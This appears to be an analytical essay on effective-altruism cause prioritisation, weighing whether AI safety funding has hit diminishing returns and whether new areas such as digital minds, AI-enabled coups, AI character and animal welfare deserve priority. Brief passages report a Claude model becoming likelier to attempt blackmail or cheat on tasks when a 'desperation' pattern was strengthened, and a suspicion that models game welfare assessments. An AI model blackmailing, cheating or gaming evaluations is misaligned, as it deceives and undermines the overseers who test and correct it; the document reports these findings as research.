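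Work might also do more good if powerful AI does come soon. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) calls this "leverage" and keeps it separate from the probability that AI comes soon. It lists two common arguments for higher leverage: fewer people will have worked on the problem by then, and the risk of AI takeover is higher. As the title suggests, Forethought doesn't find them conclusive. The first argument is about r, so a donor who has already adjusted for neglectedness shouldn't count it again in k. The second raises the scale of the problem but may lower its solvability, since a very high risk could be very hard to reduce.

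Better research opportunities are a stronger reason to think that k has risen. In 2022 much of the field had to reason about systems that didn't exist, but researchers can now study AI agents that deceive or evade controls. Asya Bergal, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, made technical safety grants in 2021 while also funding "capacity building" (recruiting and training people for the field). In *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, Bergal recalls thinking that the capacity-building team had several times, perhaps ten times, as much impact, and says that technical opportunities now look "significantly better". Bergal still thinks capacity building is underrated, and so has no obvious motive to exaggerate the improvement in technical research.

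Some governments can also use research. A new test for dangerous capabilities achieved little when no public body could run it or make companies act on the result. Britain now has an institute that tests models, and the European Commission can fine companies.

Other changes lower k. Suppose a new research group needs two years before it produces anything useful. If transformative AI is ten years away, the group is productive for 80% of the time that donors fund it. With five years left, the share is 60%, so each dollar achieves a quarter less. With three years left, it is 33%, less than half the original figure. Training programmes and academic posts take longer to produce results, so shorter timelines reduce their value more.

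The politics have become harder in Washington, where the president is hostile to regulation and supporters of safety laws face well-funded opponents. The value of policy work has probably risen in Brussels and fallen in Congress, a difference that a single k for the whole field hides. *AI safety landscape and strategic gaps*, the summary of Dickens's review for Rethink Priorities, suggests moving towards work that produces results quickly, such as demonstrating dangerous capabilities to decision-makers and helping newsrooms explain the risks.

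These effects multiply. If nearer dates have doubled k, better research opportunities have doubled it again and lack of time has cut it by a quarter, then k is three times as high as in 2022. That more than offsets the fall in the next dollar's value if returns follow a square root, but leaves it at about half its 2022 level if they are logarithmic. These inputs are guesses, though not extreme ones, and the answer could easily go either way.

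### Coefficient Giving's tripled grants

Mendel (2025) reports in *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* that Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team gave $40 million in 2024 and would give over $140 million in 2025. The team had also tripled in size, to three grant investigators. It judged that the distribution of impact per dollar "stayed about the same" as its grantmaking grew, with funding for both the very best and the weakest grants tripling.

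Logarithmic returns would predict something quite different. The last dollar of the $140 million should do 29% as much good as the last dollar of the $40 million, and the added $100 million should on average do half as much. Even under square-root returns, the last dollar should do only 53% as much. (The comparison is a little unfair because other donors fund the same field. The field's known funding went from about $240 million to $566 million, which would cut the value of the last dollar to 42%, or by somewhat less if the 2024 figure is too low.)

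A backlog would explain the result without contradicting diminishing returns. Suppose technical AI safety has twelve areas of research, and one grantmaker can follow four of them well enough to give $12 million to each, or $48 million in total. Three grantmakers could cover all twelve areas and give $144 million, and each dollar would do as much good as before. A fourth would have no new area to cover and would have to fund less promising projects in the existing ones.

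This fits what the team's members describe. A colleague of Mendel's commented that without him there would have been fewer and worse grants for theory and interpretability, because the colleague knew those areas less well. The colleague also suspected that there were more areas of similar size that nobody at Coefficient Giving had time for. The shortage dates back to at least 2023, when Coefficient Giving's recruitment post *New roles on my team* described its technical safety giving as far below where it should be at equilibrium.

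If the backlog explanation is right, Coefficient Giving was short of grantmakers rather than money in 2024 and 2025. A donor who could find good projects without its help would still have had plenty to fund.

The supply of projects may also have grown, partly because the grantmakers sought them out. In February 2025 Mendel and two colleagues offered $40 million for proposals in 21 research areas. According to Mendel, a researcher named Jason Gross asked for $10,000 to pay for computing in one experiment. After several conversations, Mendel gave Gross and Rajashree Agrawal $1 million to attempt something larger. They founded Theorem, a start-up that works on proving mathematically that software does what it should, and later raised money at a high valuation. The founders say they would have been very unlikely to be so ambitious without the grant.

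Theorem is good evidence that a grantmaker can create a project that would not have come in as an application. It is weaker evidence about impact per dollar, because a high valuation shows that investors expect profits, and it will take years to learn whether Theorem makes AI safer.

The team could also be wrong about its own grants. Mendel was recruiting when he published the claim, the people who judged the grants had also made them, and most of the 2025 projects can't have produced much by November of that year. If returns were exactly logarithmic, the team would have to be overrating its last 2025 dollar by a factor of 3.5 relative to its last 2024 dollar. Under square-root returns, the factor would be 1.9. Nobody can measure the value of safety research to within a factor of two, so an error of that size could easily go unnoticed.

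One critic in the comments thought most of Coefficient Giving's grantmakers lacked a good technical understanding of the hardest parts of alignment, and so passed over work that experts in those areas would fund. If so, impact per dollar may have been consistently low. The critic also thought one grantmaker with that understanding could roughly double the amount of really well-directed money, which would again make staff the scarce input.

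The backlog is the most convincing of these explanations for 2025, because grants and staff grew by about the same factor and Coefficient Giving had described the problem two years earlier. But a backlog can't keep returns level forever. Muehlhauser said in May 2026 that one reason good organisations have funding gaps is that more money there wouldn't meet Coefficient Giving's standard, which is how diminishing returns appear to a funder.

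Coefficient Giving made most of its catastrophic-risk grants above $20 million in 2026. It has also shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. One would expect returns to diminish first on larger grants to groups it already funds, and shorter investigations may let more weak projects through. But organisations that no longer wait months for an answer can start sooner.

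Faster spending also doesn't prove that the next dollar will do as much good as the last. Coefficient Giving believes that money received today is worth more than money received in two years. A funder that believes this should make weaker grants now, because its money would do even less good later.

### When a shortage of money is a bad sign

The size of a cause's budget is some evidence of its quality, because other funders choose partly on merit. A cause may be short of money because people who looked into it found little worth funding. The neglectedness formula doesn't account for this.

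Suppose two causes look equally promising to an outsider, and well-informed funders who share the outsider's values give $900 million to cause A and $100 million to cause B. These funders have moved money around until the last dollar does the same good in each. With logarithmic returns, k must then be nine times as high for A. An outsider who assumes that k is equal will wrongly expect a dollar to do nine times as much good in B. A cause with no funding would probably be worse than either, because these funders would have given to it if the first dollar had done enough good.

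The same argument applies when other funders know only a little more than the outsider. Let p be the part of k that the outsider can judge and u the part that only other funders know about, which averages zero. Marginal impact is then (p + u)/r. If funders spread money at random, r is unrelated to u, and the outsider can expect a marginal impact of p/r, as in the simple formula. If funders favour causes with a high u, a small budget is a sign of a low u, and the neglected cause has a smaller advantage than its budget implies. In the example, if k were three times as high for A, instead of nine times, a dollar would do three times as much good in B.

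This weakens the comparison between AI safety and biosecurity. Coefficient Giving knows both fields well and gives about five times as much to AI as to biosecurity. A small donor who shares its values can't infer from the smaller budget that an extra dollar does five times as much good in biosecurity. If Coefficient Giving had divided its money perfectly between the two, the last dollar would do equal good in both. It probably hasn't, because a shortage of grantmakers has kept it from spending as much as it wants.

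Neglect is therefore a better sign when it comes from a difference in values, as 80,000 Hours thought it did for AI safety. 80,000 Hours cites an argument that someone who cares about a problem X times as much as the average person should expect X times as much impact from working on it, judged by their own values. Legal limits on funders are also unrelated to a cause's merits, so the gap they leave in lobbying is more promising than a gap in technical research that Coefficient Giving has examined and declined to fill.

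As more donors come to share effective altruists' worries about AI, the remaining funding gaps in AI safety are more likely to reflect a lack of good projects. Few donors take digital minds seriously, so a shortage of money there is more like the one in AI safety ten years ago, although it may also mean that nobody has found anything useful to fund.

### Increasing returns

Some work does more good per dollar as it grows. In *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change*, the philosopher Antonin Broi challenges effective altruists' reliance on diminishing returns and "low-hanging fruit". For example, if a law needs 51 votes and everybody knows how each legislator will vote, winning over the 51st supporter passes the law, while winning over the 30th has no effect.

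In real campaigns nobody knows the count in advance, so each new supporter has some chance of being decisive. That chance is small when the law is either far from passing or sure to pass. On the logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that modellers often use for this, the next unit of effort raises the chance of success 2.8 times as much when that chance is 50% as when it is 10%. Extra help therefore achieves more once a campaign has gone from hopeless to evenly matched, even though the campaign has become less neglected.

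Research can work in a similar way if only a complete solution counts. A half-finished vaccine protects nobody, and every step towards a finished one is necessary. If alignment has to be nearly perfect to prevent a takeover, early and late contributions may be about equally valuable. If there are many partial protections, such as better monitoring, tighter security and tests before release, each can lower the risk on its own, and the usual diminishing returns are more plausible. Most of the field's current work is of this second kind.

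A new testing organisation has to hire engineers, build its tools and get access to a company's models before it learns anything, so its first million dollars may achieve less than its second. In a competitive market, a firm whose average costs fall as it grows can undercut its rivals and expand until those costs stop falling. Charities don't reliably reach that point, because donors may not notice that a charity would be more efficient if it were larger.

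80,000 Hours replies that increasing returns are probably more common inside organisations than across whole problem areas, and that even a tiny field may have diminishing returns because the first people in it learn whether it is promising. AI safety, with $1.85 billion in funding and well over 100 organisations, seems too large for start-up costs to outweigh diminishing returns across the field. Start-up costs are a more serious problem for calculations about very small fields. With logarithmic returns and the same k, a dollar would do 1,850 times as much good in a field with $1 million as in AI safety, and infinitely more in a field with nothing. 80,000 Hours avoids the most extreme results by assuming that any problem already gets at least $1 million unless a thorough search shows otherwise.

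### The evidence for diminishing returns

Defenders of neglectedness argue that returns must eventually fall, because an intervention that stayed extremely cheap at any scale would soon have impossible effects. A charity might save a life for $100 in special circumstances, but if it could keep doing so, it could save everyone on Earth for $800 billion, less than the world spends on global health in three years. The possible reduction in AI risk is also limited. If the first $1 billion cut a 5% risk by half a percentage point and every later billion did the same, the risk would be gone after $10 billion. This argument doesn't show that returns have already started to fall at $1.85 billion.

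They also point out that the number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years for decades, but keeping up that pace now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Economists have found similar patterns in other fields.

Critics reply that this evidence shows diminishing returns only because it measures progress as a percentage improvement. Chips today hold roughly a million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, so each researcher adds tens of thousands of times more transistors a year than a researcher did then. For somebody choosing a charity, the number of lives saved matters more than the percentage by which a treatment improves.

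Both measures fit AI safety poorly because a risk can't fall below zero, while the number of transistors on a chip can keep growing. If each advance removes the same percentage of the remaining risk, each lowers the risk by less than the one before, even if advances don't get harder to make. For example, if the risk is 10% and each advance removes a tenth of what is left, the first lowers the risk by 1 percentage point and the tenth by about 0.4. This supports diminishing returns in the long run, but it is less relevant to a field that has only just begun to lower the risk, where better tools and earlier discoveries could still make new researchers more productive.

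There is less evidence of diminishing returns in lobbying and elections. Defenders of the idea cite studies finding that lobbying works best on issues that get little public attention, and that advertising seems to matter more in primaries than in general elections. But these studies compare different issues or types of election, so they don't show that each extra dollar spent on the same one achieves less than the last.

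Together, these arguments make some decline likely, but they don't establish the logarithmic rate. The claim that AI safety dollars have lost some of their value since 2022 is therefore much more secure than an estimate that they have lost 84%.

### Particular people and particular jobs

The formula gives the marginal impact of an average worker, but few people are average in every field. 80,000 Hours thinks the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times as much impact as the median. Under logarithmic returns, and holding k constant, the growth in staff since 2022 has cut the value of an average AI safety worker by a factor of two to three and a half. For someone who would be four times as productive in AI safety as in the next-best cause, that advantage outweighs this fall.

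Some critics go further and think altruists should compare combinations of person and cause instead of causes alone. They also argue that an entrepreneur wouldn't avoid an industry just because it had attracted a lot of money. The analogy is weak, because an entrepreneur can profit by taking customers from a rival, but an altruist who does what somebody else would have done adds nothing. The point about personal fit is much stronger, though people can rarely tell in advance whether they will be among the top performers. Many of the qualities that make someone exceptional in one field, such as good judgement and persistence, would also help in another.

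The value of the next worker also differs between jobs within AI safety. When Coefficient Giving offered Mendel a job in 2024, he was the only candidate left, and nobody else would have received an offer if he had declined. Bergal thinks many of the people large research and policy organisations are now hiring could found or help lead a capacity-building organisation, and would do more good there.

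Bergal's evidence that such organisations work comes mostly from surveys. In 2023 her team asked 329 people who were working on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, what had most influenced their careers. Without prompting, 60% named an organisation or programme that the team funded among their top four influences. The survey left out people who attended the same programmes and then did something else, and some respondents might have entered the field anyway. Recruiting also becomes less valuable if each new recruit adds less. But if a recruiter brings in three people who wouldn't otherwise have joined, and each does half as much good as a worker did in 2022, the recruiter does 1.5 times as much good as one of those workers.

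## Whether the success of AI safety is what produces new priorities

An extra dollar or worker probably does less good in AI safety than it did in 2022, so some altruists should now find better opportunities elsewhere. The new priorities inside AI may have the same explanation. Altruists persuaded enough people to work on AI safety that the value of the next worker fell, and they moved on to problems that were still neglected. If so, effective altruism has a natural form of cause renewal, in which new top priorities replace older ones as the older ones attract enough effort or the world changes.

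### Three causes of a new priority

A new area can overtake AI safety as a priority through displacement, discovery or a change in the world. Displacement happens when returns in AI safety fall until the next worker does more good in the new area, even though that area is no more promising than before. Discovery happens when people who already work on AI notice a problem that others had missed. Finally, advances in AI can change the world in ways that make a problem urgent, or possible to work on, for the first time.

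The success of AI safety produces new priorities as a side effect only through displacement, when crowding in the field leads people to work on other problems. Someone who learns that AI could help a general seize power has the same reason to work on that problem whether AI safety employs 400 people or 4,000. A larger field probably makes more discoveries, so success can also lead to new priorities that way, but those priorities come from the field's research rather than from crowding.

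One test is whether a move to a new area would have made sense if AI safety had stayed as small as it was in 2022. Suppose the new area gets $5 million a year. AI safety got about $300 million in 2022, 60 times as much. With logarithmic returns, the next dollar would already have done more good in the new area in 2022 if its combined importance and solvability were more than 1/60 of AI safety's. AI safety is now expected to get $1.85 billion, which lowers the threshold to 1/370.

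The growth of AI safety therefore changes the decision only for donors who put the ratio between 1/370 and 1/60. A donor who puts it at a tenth should already have preferred the new area in 2022, and one who puts it at a thousandth should still prefer AI safety. The range is narrower for someone choosing a career, because the number of workers has grown by a factor of only 2 to 3.5. People can easily disagree about the importance of digital minds by a factor of 100, so most disputes about whether to work on them have little to do with how fast AI safety has grown.

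Four areas that have gained attention since 2023 are a useful test of whether the success of AI safety produces new priorities: digital minds, AI-enabled concentration of power, AI character, and the effects of AI on animals.

| Area | An early argument | Who works on it or pays for it in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Digital minds | Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) warned of "mind crime" | Longview, Macroscopic, Anthropic, Eleos AI, several universities |
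| AI-enabled concentration of power | OpenAI's charter (2018) promised to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power" | Forethought, and probably some general AI safety funders |
| AI character | Anthropic researchers proposed in 2021 that AI assistants be helpful, honest and harmless | Anthropic, OpenAI, Forethought |
| Effects on animals | Peter Singer and Yip Fai Tse argued in 2022 that AI ethics should include animals | Sentient Futures and some animal welfare groups |

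All four ideas are older than the boom in AI safety. The field had only a few hundred people in 2022, so crowding was not the reason anyone proposed them. Crowding could still have led people to give the four areas higher priority since then, and the best evidence on that is the reasons people gave for taking them up.

### Digital minds

Bostrom worried that a powerful AI might create huge numbers of conscious minds inside its simulations and then mistreat or delete them. For a long time, mostly philosophers studied the subject. *Digital Minds in 2025* (Caviola, Saad and Millership, 2026) reports that a growing number of researchers, AI companies and donors came to take the once niche topic seriously. In 2025 Longview, Macroscopic and the Navigation Fund ran the first large call for funding proposals on AI consciousness and welfare. Longview opened another in 2026, offering up to $2 million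 for a project and $55,000 to $150,000 a year for a research fellow, according to the grants listing *Longview Digital Minds*. Good Ventures, which had stopped funding research on digital minds, now seems open to it again.

Anthropic has gone further on AI welfare than the other AI companies. It hired Kyle Fish to study the welfare of its models, and it has let some of them end distressing conversations. Eleos AI, a nonprofit that studies AI welfare, has assessed several of Anthropic's models.

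The people who have taken up digital minds mostly cite changes in AI as their reason. The University of Toronto's *Artificial Consciousness Initiative*, a three-year project that began this autumn with Longview's support, says that questions "that were once speculative are becoming pressing". In a survey that Caviola and Saad helped run, most experts put the chance of conscious AI by 2050 at 50% or more. These are reasons to study digital minds regardless of how many people work on AI safety.

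Researchers who study the insides of models for safety reasons have also given people who care about AI welfare something to investigate. The Digital Minds Newsletter reports that Anthropic's interpretability team found 171 internal patterns in a Claude model that work somewhat like emotions. When the researchers strengthened the pattern for desperation, the model was more likely to attempt blackmail or cheat on its tasks. Strengthening the pattern for calm made both less likely. The team doesn't claim that Claude feels anything.

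### AI-enabled concentration of power

OpenAI's 2018 promise was only a phrase in its charter. The detailed argument came much later, in a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. Anyone who wants to seize a country today needs soldiers and officials to obey, and they can refuse. *AI character is a big deal* (MacAskill and Davidson, 2026) gives the example of the 1991 Soviet coup, in which the plotters ordered special forces to storm the building where Boris Yeltsin was sheltering. The commanders refused, and the coup collapsed. If AI systems did the soldiers' work and obeyed whoever controlled them, a small group could take power without persuading anybody.

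This is the clearest case of discovery, because the researchers found a new danger by following their existing questions further. Carlsmith lists the coups report among the work of a team at Open Philanthropy that he joined in 2019 and later led. The team investigated whether advanced AI would come soon, develop fast, have big effects and be dangerous. Davidson had already studied how quickly AI might improve. The danger of a coup depends heavily on that speed, because rivals can do little against a group whose AI suddenly becomes much better than everyone else's.

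Funding for work against concentrated power is hard to trace. Manifund reports that SFF divided its 2026 round into Main, Freedom and Fairness tracks. SFF expected to recommend $2 million to $4 million in the Freedom track but ended up recommending $31.2 million. Some of that may fund work against concentrated power, but the track's name is weak evidence of what its grants support.

MacAskill calls AI-enabled power grabs a "totally neglected" area, and thinks making the problem more concrete might be the best thing that someone with the ability could do. His claim is about how little attention the area gets. It would be just as true if AI safety had never grown, so it isn't evidence that AI safety's growth produced the new priority.

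### AI character

AI companies now write long descriptions of how their models should behave. OpenAI has a "model spec", and Anthropic published a 20,000-word constitution for Claude in January 2026. Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, discuss how Anthropic uses it in training. Amanda Askell, one of the researchers behind the 2021 proposal, now heads "personality alignment" at the company.

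MacAskill and Davidson think these two documents are why AI character has begun to get attention. They argue from the subject's importance and say they haven't discussed neglectedness, though they expect it would strengthen their case. In one example, an AI that manages logistics notices someone ordering DNA samples and laboratory equipment from many suppliers to a single address. It alerts the authorities if its developers trained it to be a good citizen, but does nothing if they trained it only to do its job. A company has to make such choices only once its AI can run a logistics department, so change in the world explains the rise of AI character much better than crowding does.

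The main objection is that competition will settle what AI systems are like, whatever anyone decides now. *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution* (2026), a blog post by someone at OpenAI, offers a little support for this. Its author prompted both ChatGPT and Claude and found their responses more similar than different, even though the two companies' documents read very differently. MacAskill and Davidson reply to the objection that market pressure has little effect on how AI behaves in rare situations. Hardly anyone will choose an AI for its conduct in a constitutional crisis, so a company could improve that conduct at almost no cost. They also think that early choices shape what the public expects. People used to AI with ethical commitments may be horrified by one that helps with anything legal, while people used to pure tools may resent an AI that objects.

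Joe Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic have little to do with crowding either. He expects the stakes to rise as AI systems gain influence, thinks his background suits the work, and wants to see firsthand how companies develop advanced AI after years of writing about it from a distance. He takes seriously the objection that most takeover risk comes from AI that disobeys its developers' instructions, in which case better instructions won't help much, and he concedes that Anthropic may already attract too much of the field's talent. Someone whose main aim was to avoid crowded work would probably not have joined Anthropic, although the group that works on Claude's constitution is much smaller than the company's whole safety staff.

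### AI's effects on animals

AI may change how farms breed, house and kill animals, and AI systems will influence what people think of these practices. Part of the effort to deal with this has come from animal advocates who took an interest in AI, rather than from AI safety researchers looking for a new cause. One group, AI for Animals, renamed itself Sentient Futures in 2025 and added digital minds to its work. Its staff and people from Anima International, an animal welfare group, recommended that the EU's code of practice for AI companies cover risks to non-human welfare. The code now lists these among the risks companies should consider, according to Caviola and colleagues.

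Of the people discussed here, only Dickens compares a new area's funding directly with AI safety's. He supposes that AI which follows human values has an 80% chance of being good for animals, because most people care about animals and advanced technology could make factory farming unnecessary. That leaves a 20% chance of a bad outcome, yet work on AI and animals gets far less than 20% as much money as AI safety. According to the summary of his review, this work's share of AI safety resources is below 5%.

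If 20% really measured how important and solvable the problem is relative to AI safety, and the area got exactly 5% as much money, the next dollar would do four times as much good there as in AI safety. Five percent of the $566 million that AI safety received in 2025 is $28 million. That would have been 9% of AI safety's 2022 budget of $300 million, and the next dollar would still have done about twice as much good for animals. So animals would have had the advantage even if AI safety hadn't grown, and its growth roughly doubled that advantage. Dickens calls this an extremely basic case and thinks animals are probably a less important concern than extinction, so 20% may be too high. If the figure were 7%, the next dollar would do more good for animals only because AI safety has grown.

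### Where crowding does play a part

MacAskill comes closest to arguing that the success of AI safety produces new priorities. Part of his case is that pay and training now draw people into AI safety without altruists' help. But he first argues that the other problems are at least as important as technical alignment, and that claim doesn't depend on how much funding alignment has.

He also has a different explanation for why altruists were slow to take them up, which is that very few people look for new causes any more. Those who understand AI best are busy with existing projects. If he's right, the success of AI safety may have delayed some new priorities by occupying the people most likely to notice them.

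People's stated reasons don't fully explain why their priorities change. A donor who runs out of good AI safety projects to fund might become interested in digital minds without ever describing AI safety as crowded. The first large call for proposals on digital minds came in 2025, when AI safety funding was growing fast, which fits that explanation. But chatbots had also become far more lifelike by then, which could explain the timing equally well.

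Displacement therefore looks like a real but minor cause. It has raised the rank of all four areas and may have been the deciding factor for a few donors, but none of the areas depended on it.

### How long small areas stay neglected

A small area can lose its advantage quickly. A $2 million grant would raise a $5 million budget by 40%, but AI safety's by only about 0.1%. If the small area's budget doubled every year, it would reach $40 million after three years. Under logarithmic returns, the next dollar would then do an eighth as much good as it would today.

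This complicates MacAskill's advice that most people should pursue other careers for now and switch when the new areas are ready for them. By the time an area has organisations that can hire, it will also be less neglected. Waiting still makes sense for someone who would achieve nothing without colleagues or a mentor, but for someone who could start an organisation or do useful research alone, much of the value comes from entering early.

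New priority areas may overcome their shortages of people sooner than AI safety did. MacAskill expects that once AI can do a job, an organisation will be able to buy as much of that labour as it can afford, without recruiting or training anyone. A small field with a rich donor could then grow in months. The main shortage would be of knowledge about which questions to work on, which favours the few people who have already thought about the area.

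Companies will enter some areas of AI safety and avoid others. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings teach a model how to behave, is an encouraging precedent. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017, partly for safety reasons. OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT in 2022, and it then became standard across the industry. A donor who funded the method in 2017 would have sped up something valuable, but by 2023 the same donation would mostly have paid for ordinary product development.

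Parts of AI character are also getting more attention, since companies want assistants that customers like. Companies have much less reason to work out how an AI should act when two branches of government give it conflicting orders. No one can count on them to prevent the concentration of power, because an AI company or its government might be the one that gains it. Few customers will pay more for an AI that considers the welfare of chickens, although Dickens reports that some leading AI companies are open to testing their models for this.

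Digital minds are harder to predict. Anthropic employs people to work on AI welfare, and Adam Bales and Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind have written about how societies could live with disagreement over AI consciousness. Microsoft's head of AI is publicly hostile to the whole subject.

### Empty because they are hard?

Some of these areas may have few people because there is little anyone can usefully do. The philosopher David Chalmers surveyed the available tests and concluded that none can settle whether an AI is conscious. The Digital Minds Newsletter reports that Zvi Mowshowitz suspects Anthropic's models learn to do well in welfare assessments. Measurements inside one model suggested that it was markedly happier once it detected that the welfare team was asking the questions. If researchers can't distinguish a contented model from one that has learned to seem contented, they can't easily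 tell whether their work is helping.

Dickens set aside digital minds and AI-enabled coups because he saw no way to solve them in time. This is a strong objection to trying to solve these problems completely, but a weaker one to pursuing smaller aims. Letting a model leave an abusive conversation takes little effort and doesn't require a theory of consciousness. Similarly, a government can require military AI to refuse illegal orders before it knows how to prevent every kind of coup.

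Work on AI takeover also looked close to hopeless in 2014, when researchers had no powerful systems to study. The problem became easier to work on as AI advanced, and the few who had started early were ready. The same could happen with digital minds, but people could make that argument for other obscure subjects too, and many of those have stayed obscure for good reasons. Funders' decisions after their first grants are better evidence. Longview decided to run another funding round for digital minds, with particular interest in AI introspection and legal frameworks, which suggests that it found enough worth funding in the first.

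More work on model welfare could also do harm. Suleyman (2026), who runs Microsoft AI, argues in *A warning about ‘model welfare’* that AI systems have no feelings and that companies must not train them to act as if they did. Anthropic writes in Claude's constitution that it isn't sure whether Claude's interests matter morally. Suleyman thinks an AI that learns that its moral status is uncertain may come to expect freedoms and rights, and that people might then be unable to control it.

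His argument bears mainly on what companies teach their models, and much less on whether anyone should study consciousness. A reliable test showing that today's models aren't conscious would help his case. Still, if he's right about training, some of the money now going to AI welfare makes AI takeover more likely, and counting workers or dollars wouldn't reveal that effect. The dispute also means that steady growth in the field isn't assured. Caviola and colleagues note that lawmakers in Ohio, South Carolina and Washington have introduced bills to ban legal personhood for AI.

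The four areas differ a lot in difficulty. AI character seems the easiest, because a few companies can change it directly and researchers can test the results. Concentration of power is probably the hardest, since the people who would have to accept limits are the ones who stand to gain from it. An altruist who treats the four as one neglected group could easily choose the area where they can do the least.

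### Neglected solutions to well-funded problems

An altruist who thinks AI safety has become crowded can still look for neglected solutions within it. *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* proposes measuring neglectedness by the people and money behind a particular solution instead of the whole problem. For example, the world spends hundreds of millions of dollars a year on preventing nuclear war, but very little on working out how to feed people afterwards if soot blocks the sunlight. The post also points out that 80,000 Hours illustrates neglectedness with childhood vaccination, which is a solution rather than a problem.

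Suppose a problem gets $1 billion a year, with $990 million going to approach A and $10 million to approach B. If each approach has its own logarithmic returns, the next dollar does more good in B unless A is at least 99 times as promising, which can't be worked out from the $1 billion total alone.

Spending on A can still lower the value of B by leaving less of the problem to solve. If A cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 10% to 8%, and B would remove a fixed share of whatever risk is left, B loses a fifth of its value. This effect is small next to a 99-fold difference in funding when little of the problem has been solved. It becomes much larger when a problem is nearly solved. For example, bed nets would do little good in a country where a vaccine had already wiped out malaria.

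Commenters on the post raised the good objection that a neglected solution to a popular problem is more likely to be neglected for a reason. One of them worked in biotechnology on aptamers, molecules that can recognise other molecules. A company that sells aptamer sensors has almost no competitors among makers of aptamer sensors, but it also competes with everybody else who sells laboratory tests, and customers who just want a good test won't care how it works. Similarly, an unusual method for aligning AI may have nobody else working on it, but it has to beat every other method that could do the same job.

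Commenters also discussed how much the choice of solution matters. One estimated that giving cash to very poor people does roughly 100 times as much direct good as spending by people in rich countries, and that malaria nets do more than 1,000 times as much. On those figures, choosing to help the poor at all accounts for a factor of 100, and choosing nets over cash adds another factor of ten. Another commenter recalled a presentation by Toby Ord in which health programmes within poor countries differed about 100-fold. If that is closer to the truth, finding the right solution can matter as much as finding the right cause.

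Looking for neglected solutions makes sense for a donor, who can fund something else next year, but it is a less useful guide for a student. One commenter warned that the best solutions change too often to plan a career of 10 or 20 years around, whereas a whole problem area is broad enough to aim for.

Some neglected work is within AI safety itself. MacAskill gives the examples of AI control and information security, which people in the field recognized as important when almost nobody was working on them. That did not require anyone to decide that AI safety had enough people. Lobbying, which the largest funder can barely support, may be a current example.

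### What climate donors did

Climate change was well funded long before AI safety was, and some climate donors responded by looking for neglected solutions. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs who have promised to give away part of their wealth, recommended the Clean Air Task Force in 2018 and set up a climate fund in 2020. It favoured technologies that got less attention than solar and wind, such as advanced nuclear reactors, deep geothermal energy, carbon capture and cleaner ways to make cement and steel. The groups it supported mostly campaigned for public research money and tax credits.

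The reasoning combined neglectedness with an argument about where emissions will come from. Solar and wind already attracted enormous investment. The United States produces only about an eighth of the world's carbon dioxide, so most emissions would remain even if it eliminated all of its own. A new technology that becomes cheap can spread everywhere, as solar panels did after subsidies in Germany and other countries helped create a mass market. A small grant that helps win a large public research programme could therefore affect emissions in countries where the donor never works.

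These technologies did win public support. Congress expanded the tax credit for carbon capture in 2018, and in 2021 it set aside $3.5 billion for plants that remove carbon dioxide from the air. In 2025 it cut short the tax credits for wind and solar but largely kept those for nuclear power, geothermal energy and carbon capture. Donors who backed the overlooked technologies had, perhaps by luck, chosen ones that Republicans were willing to keep subsidizing.

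It's much harder to say how much of this the donors caused, because oil companies also wanted the carbon capture credit and had far more money to lobby for it. The effect on the climate is also small so far. In 2025 the world's carbon capture plants could handle about 50 million tonnes of CO2 a year, a little over 0.1% of emissions. The plan was always to make technologies cheap over decades, so this doesn't mean it has failed, but the donors' reasoning remains mostly untested.

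The donors kept trying to solve the same problem, so their move is more like switching from a popular research method to an overlooked one within AI safety than like switching from AI safety to digital minds. Removing carbon from the air also didn't stay neglected for long. Three years after Founders Pledge made its recommendation, the government committed billions of dollars to the field, and a private donor's next dollar there mattered much less.

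Climate philanthropy also shows how easily people misjudge what is neglected. The post on neglected solutions described rainforest protection as highly effective, with only "a lonely few organizations" working on it. A commenter who pointed readers to Founders Pledge's survey of the field replied that almost nothing in climate philanthropy is as well funded as natural solutions like forests, and that conservation philanthropy may be larger than all of climate philanthropy. The post missed this money because much of it is labeled conservation. People could make the same mistake about AI-enabled concentration of power, since many groups that defend courts, elections and a free press work on part of the problem without mentioning AI.
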